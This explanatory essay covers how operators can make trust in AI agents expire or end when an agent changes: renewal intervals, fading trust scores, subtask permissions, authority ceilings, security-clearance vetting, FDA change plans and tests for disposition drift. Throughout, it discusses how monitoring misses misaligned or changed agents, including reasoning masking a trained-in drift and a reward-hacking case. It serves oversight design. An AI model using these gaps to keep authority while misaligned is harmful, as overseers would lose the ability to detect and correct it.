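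Gates also have an advantage when monitoring is light, because they can treat missing evidence as a failure. The company could let its agent release code only if reviewers have examined at least 200 of its actions in the past month. At a 5% review rate, the agent would only just meet this condition. If reviews stopped, it would lose the permission within weeks, even though nobody had caught it doing anything wrong.

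## Trust that expires or ends when the agent changes

An operator can revoke trust only after somebody notices a problem. The operator can also set trust to end automatically, either at a fixed time or whenever the agent changes. Both methods also interrupt agents that still behave well, so they are worthwhile only if they catch enough agents that no longer do.

### Expiry

Under *expiry*, a relaxation of monitoring ends at a set time unless someone renews it, whereas an ordinary relaxation continues until someone ends it.

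Suppose the company re-examines its agent every T weeks before renewing its trust, and each examination catches a changed agent with probability s. The agent could change at any point between two examinations, so the next one is T/2 weeks away on average. Each miss adds another T weeks, and examiners miss a changed agent 1/s − 1 times on average before they catch it. The average delay is therefore

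T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2).

The table gives this delay in weeks.

| Time between examinations | s = 10% | s = 50% | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 247 | 39 | 16 |
| 13 weeks | 124 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 weeks | 38 | 6 | 2 |

If examiners catch half of changed agents, moving from half-yearly to four-weekly examinations cuts the delay from 39 weeks to 6.

How much regular re-examination helps depends on how often the changed agent does harm. At a 5% review rate, reviewers need about four weeks on average to catch an agent that does harm ten times a week, so an examination every six months adds little. They need about 40 weeks to catch one that does harm once a week, and an examination every four weeks would usually find it much sooner.

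The company could also spend more on each examination. One that never missed would cut the average delay to T/2, a third of the delay at s = 50%. On a fixed budget, it would be the better choice if it cost less than three times as much.

The formula assumes that each examination has an independent chance of success. Suppose instead that examiners always recognize one kind of change and never recognize another, and that the two are equally common. They still catch half of changed agents on the first attempt, but they never catch the rest. Repeating the same examination won't detect the second kind of change, so the company should vary its methods.

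### Renewal by habit

Expiry fails if people renew trust without checking the agent's behavior. Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission requests, and they could just as easily approve a request to renew a well-behaved agent's permissions without reviewing it.

If the company's examiners look properly at only one renewal in five, and catch half of changed agents when they do, s is 10%. Renewals every four weeks then have an average delay of 38 weeks, about the same as renewals every half-year that are all examined properly. The company would process more than six times as many renewals with almost no reduction in delay. A shorter interval can also lengthen the delay, because people tend to stop reading frequent routine requests. With automatic renewal, s is zero and a changed agent keeps its trust indefinitely.

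A renewal should therefore require evidence gathered since the last one. Ordinary reviews cover only about 200 actions in four weeks, so the company also has to gather evidence specifically for the renewal, for instance by testing the agent, reading its memory closely or reviewing everything it does for a few days.

The company could also measure s by occasionally submitting a deliberately altered copy of the agent for renewal and checking whether the examiners notice.

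### Scores that fade when an agent is idle

Trust can also expire gradually, as Sato (2026) proposes in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*. The document is an individual's Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops internet standards, and is not itself a standard.

Sato gives each agent five scores between 0 and 1, all starting at 0.5. Software calculates them from a signed log that the agent can't edit.

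| Score | What it measures | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches which of its actions the control system permits | 60 days |
| Judgment | Whether it asks people for help at the right moments | 45 days |
| Effectiveness | How often it reaches the goal of a session | 30 days |
| Precision | How rarely it has to undo its own actions | 30 days |
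| Adaptability | Whether it adjusts after the control system refuses an action | 45 days |

The system recommends a promotion when all five scores reach their thresholds, each score is based on at least 20 sessions, and none is declining. The agent must also have had no strongly negative event in the past 30 days. A person must then approve the promotion, and operators can't switch off this requirement.

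A score that receives no new evidence moves back toward 0.5. The gap must shrink by at least half in each half-life, which is 45 days for judgment scores, so a judgment score of 0.88 falls to 0.69 or lower after 45 idle days. Scores below 0.5 rise toward it, so an agent with a poor record scores higher after a period of inactivity. This contradicts another rule in the draft, that no score may rise without new evidence.

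A fading score doesn't by itself reduce an agent's authority. In Sato's example, a travel-booking agent reaches the highest level after 30 sessions and then sits idle for 45 days. Its overall score falls from 0.87 to 0.71, but the drop crosses no threshold, so the agent keeps its level.

The system recommends a reduction when any score falls below its threshold, the overall score fades too far, or a serious event such as a policy violation occurs. Operators may let the mildest recommendations take effect automatically, but a person must always approve the more urgent ones. This seems backwards, since delay is most harmful in urgent cases.

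A larger problem is that any new evidence about a score, good or bad, restarts its clock. In the running example, the company's agent takes 1,000 consequential actions a week, so its scores would hardly ever fade. If the agent became misaligned, it would keep its standing unless its performance on the five measures got worse, and none of them directly measures whether a permitted action did harm.

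An update wouldn't reset the scores either, because Sato ties them to a stable identity. A new model under the same identity inherits its predecessor's scores. Sato does warn that a high score may not carry over to a new kind of work, and recommends separate records for work with different requirements.

Idleness is a poor sign that an agent has changed. An idle agent collects no new memories and meets no new situations, although someone may update it. It would make more sense to give each piece of evidence less weight as it ages, even while newer evidence arrives. A busy agent would then have to keep earning trust, but this would reveal a change only if someone checked its recent work for harm.

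### Permissions that end with a subtask

A permission can also end when the reason for it does. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that does this for coding agents.

In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file, a test file and the command that runs the test. Partway through, it needs a second source file. A written contract for the task allows this on request, so PORTICO issues temporary permissions to read and edit the file. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws them. If the agent tries to use them again, PORTICO rejects the attempt before the file changes. The agent can't reopen the subtask just by explaining why, because a new permission requires a fresh event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval.

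Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. After the subtasks closed, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other system allowed all ten. In a separate test of outdated write permissions, the other system carried out all six forbidden changes, and PORTICO carried out none.

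These tests were small, and the result follows almost directly from the design. PORTICO also depends on a well-written contract and on every action passing through it. The useful finding is that withdrawing permissions did not reduce the number of tasks completed.

Short-lived permissions reduce what an agent can do at any one moment if it later becomes misaligned. They don't stop it from getting the same permissions on its next task, because PORTICO checks whether the task justifies a request but not whether the agent has changed since it earned the company's trust.

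### How the US government replaced periodic checks

The US government has long experience with trust that people must renew. It used to reinvestigate employees and contractors with security clearances at fixed intervals, which the Department of War gives as ten years for Secret clearances and five for Top Secret. Between investigations, someone could get into serious trouble without the government finding out for years.

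It has since moved to *continuous vetting*, in which automated checks of outside records alert officials to possible problems. The new system covered the whole national security workforce by the end of 2022. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025), the Defense Department now collects potentially damaging information three years earlier on average for Top Secret holders and seven years earlier for Secret holders.

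Earlier figures for contractors are similar. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2021) reported finding problems 2 years and 7 months before the next Top Secret reinvestigation was due and 7 years and 1 month before the next Secret one. Of the alerts that called for action, 43% had not been previously reported.

The expiry formula gives a rough check on these numbers. If problems arise evenly over time and every reinvestigation finds them, the average wait is half the interval, or two and a half years for Top Secret and five for Secret. The Top Secret figures fit this estimate well, but the Secret figures are higher, perhaps because many holders had received their clearances recently. The agencies running the reform produced all these figures, which measure how soon information arrived but not how much harm the earlier warning prevented.

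Continuous vetting creates a lot of work. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows that pending investigations prompted by alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. The council announced the end of almost all periodic reinvestigations in its main *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for that quarter, but rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

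Under rules that DCSA (2026) announced in May, contractors no longer face reinvestigation, but they must still update their security questionnaire every five years.

For AI agents, the comparison favors acting when a change is reported rather than waiting for a scheduled date. But continuous vetting of people relies on records kept by courts, police and banks, and most of the early contractor alerts were criminal or financial. Nobody keeps such records about a coding agent, though its operator can record changes to the agent itself.

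### Deciding in advance which changes trust survives

Zhang and Zhang propose a way for trust to end when an agent changes. When giving an agent authority, the user sets two limits. The *ceiling* is the full set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant. The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change after which the grant remains valid.

Below the ceiling, the agent's active authority can shrink at any time and can grow if the agent meets set conditions. If the system proposes authority that goes beyond the ceiling, the agent gets only the part within it. An agent with a good record can therefore gain more of the authority the user already agreed to, but only a new grant can raise the ceiling.

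The company might set a ceiling that lets the agent release code but not delete backups, and an envelope that allows new memories but not a new model. If the company then installed a new model, a monitor outside the agent's control would suspend the grant before the agent's next consequential action, even if that action was harmless and well below the ceiling.

Zhang and Zhang list six classes of change that can make a grant out of date.

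| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | New model, instructions or saved memory | Test the agent again |
| Capability | New tool, credential or network access | Recalculate what the agent can do, then reduce its authority or request a new grant |
| Delegation | New subagent | Give it less authority, limited to its subtask |
| Task or phase | From testing code to releasing it | Require a separate permission for the new phase |
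| Trust context | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | Track where it came from and review it before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | Weaker logging or a new approval policy | Stop until someone with higher authority approves the change |

The classes overlap, and a change in one of them doesn't automatically end the grant. The envelope decides that.

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under four assumptions, an agent can't cause an effect outside the ceilings that users set, however the agent changes. The assumptions are that every consequential action passes through the monitor, that the monitor never underestimates an action's effects, that all active and delegated authority stays within some user's ceiling, and that the agent can't alter the monitor. An action's real effects then lie within the effects the monitor approved, which lie within the agent's active authority,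 which lies within the ceiling.

The theorem covers agents that become misaligned later, because its proof doesn't depend on the agent's aims. But it doesn't limit harm below the ceiling. If the company's agent is allowed to release code without asking, a misaligned version could release harmful code the same way. The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent is still acceptable or that an action serves the user's intentions. The company should therefore set the ceiling based on what it could tolerate from a misaligned agent, without relying on the clean record.

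The envelope is harder to get right. The strictest version would end a grant whenever any byte of the agent's state changed, so it would stop the agent over many harmless changes. A version based only on the agent's list of tools would miss new instructions, new subagents and the move from testing to release. Zhang and Zhang want an envelope suited to each task, but they haven't yet measured how often theirs would stop agents unnecessarily or miss harmful changes.

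### Approving medical devices that change

Medical device regulators already use something like an envelope. A manufacturer that significantly modifies a device may have to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration again. That would be awkward for AI software, which developers often expect to keep updating.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers an alternative in which the manufacturer describes its planned changes in the original application and the agency reviews them along with the device. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* notes that this applies even to significant modifications. But the guidance also specifies when a change still requires a new submission, as Brown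 and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

The manufacturer has to commit to the list before it knows which changes will be convenient. An operator who decides after each update whether it was important will be tempted to call it minor, especially if calling it important would mean weeks of extra review.

The arrangement is easier to apply to devices than to agents, because a device's manufacturer plans its own updates and knows when it makes them. A company that rents a model from a provider may not know what the next version changes, and an agent's memory changes without anyone planning it.

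### Testing for a changed disposition

After a change to the agent suspends the trust it was granted, the operator has to decide whether to restore it. The natural test is to ask the old and new versions the same questions, but a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so some differences will be noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how large a real change must be for such a test to detect it.

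Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Only Qwen can reason before it answers. The test used 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more access than its task needs, and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings. It also included 35 harmful requests. A separate AI model judged the answers.

First, Kaplan compared each version of a model with itself. Across 40 versions and settings, two sets of answers to the self-interest questions differed by 0.6 percentage points on average, so the test rarely showed a change that wasn't there. The smallest shift it could reliably detect was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between about 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off.

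Kaplan then deliberately changed the models by training them on 6,000 medical answers, some of them subtly harmful. The table shows how many percentage points the share of aligned answers on self-interest fell, compared with a model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | Not tested |
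| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen looked unchanged until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but the same weights showed a 30-point drop with reasoning off when only 75% were harmful. Even about 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning hid roughly four-fifths of that drop. The model's reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that the training may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning lets its original safety training take effect.

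Repeated examinations can all miss this kind of change. If a company tested the 75% model only with reasoning on, the model would probably pass every time, and the change could then appear when the company turned reasoning off to save money. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off.

Readings of the model's internal activity did reveal the change. At 75%, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful version. But training on correct advice alone had already moved it about twice as far as the harmful answers then did. The readings are therefore more reliable for detecting that a model has changed than for detecting that it has become worse. An operator also needs access to the model's internals to take these readings.

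The company could run the question test at every update, save the answers, and compare them with the previous version's. Kaplan collected 790 answers per version and software scored them, so the cost would be modest. The company should compare each topic separately, because in a preliminary run an overall score across seven topics hid a clear shift in two of them.

A pass would still be limited evidence. Kaplan tested two small models in chat, the changes came from deliberate training, and the AI judges rated the questions as obviously test-like. A chat test could also miss misalignment that appears only in agentic tasks, as happened in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment. Thirty questions are also unlikely to trigger a disposition that appears only in rare situations.

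### The cost of starting again

If trust ended completely at every update, the company's agent would never be allowed to act without approval. It gets an update about every four weeks, and under the Cloud Security Alliance's waiting times, a new agent needs at least six weeks to reach that level. The company might respond by postponing updates, including those that fix safety problems.

Clearing an agent's memory also discards useful experience. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that stored experience lets an agent avoid repeating work and adapt to a particular user or codebase. But it can also keep old decisions in force, for example when a saved credential still works long after the user meant it to lapse. Deleting such credentials while keeping notes about the codebase would preserve most of the benefit.

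A partial restart is much cheaper. Suppose the company reviews the first 200 actions after each update and then returns to reviewing 5%. With 12 updates a year and $2 per review, the extra reviews cost about $4,600 a year, whereas full review all year costs $104,000. If an update made the agent do harm in 1% of its actions, reviewers would have a 63% chance of catching it within those 200 actions, compared with a 5% chance if they reviewed at the usual rate. If the agent did harm in only 0.1% of its actions, the chance would fall to about 10%, so the company would still need its minimum review rate afterwards.

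The partial restart works because it puts reviews where a known risk is highest. Restarting trust after every saved memory makes less sense, because the agent may save several a day and reviewers would soon stop taking the restarts seriously.

### Changes without a version number

Ending trust when an agent changes works only if the operator learns of the change. Zhang and Zhang's envelope, for example, responds only to changes the monitor observes, and the monitor may miss a provider's unannounced update. Kaplan cites a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

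Kaplan's results suggest that turning off reasoning can change an agent's behavior more than a visible update would, even though it changes no weights and may not appear in any version history. The operator should log such settings and treat a change in them like a change of model. Asking the model the same set of questions every week and comparing the answers may also reveal an unannounced update.

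Other changes won't appear in any log, so the company also needs a timer. Suppose it examines the agent at every update, about every four weeks, and each examination catches half of changed agents. A harmful change that arrives with an update then goes undetected for four weeks on average, and one that arrives between updates for six. But if the company stops updating the agent, the examinations stop too, even though the agent's memory keeps growing. The company should therefore examine the agent at the next update or after a fixed number of weeks, whichever comes first.

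Neither a timer nor a change log helps much when a new situation brings out a disposition the agent already had. Unless the examiners happen to recreate that situation, s is zero no matter how often they examine the agent. The ceiling is then the only part of these schemes that still limits the harm, because it applies whether or not anyone knows something is wrong.
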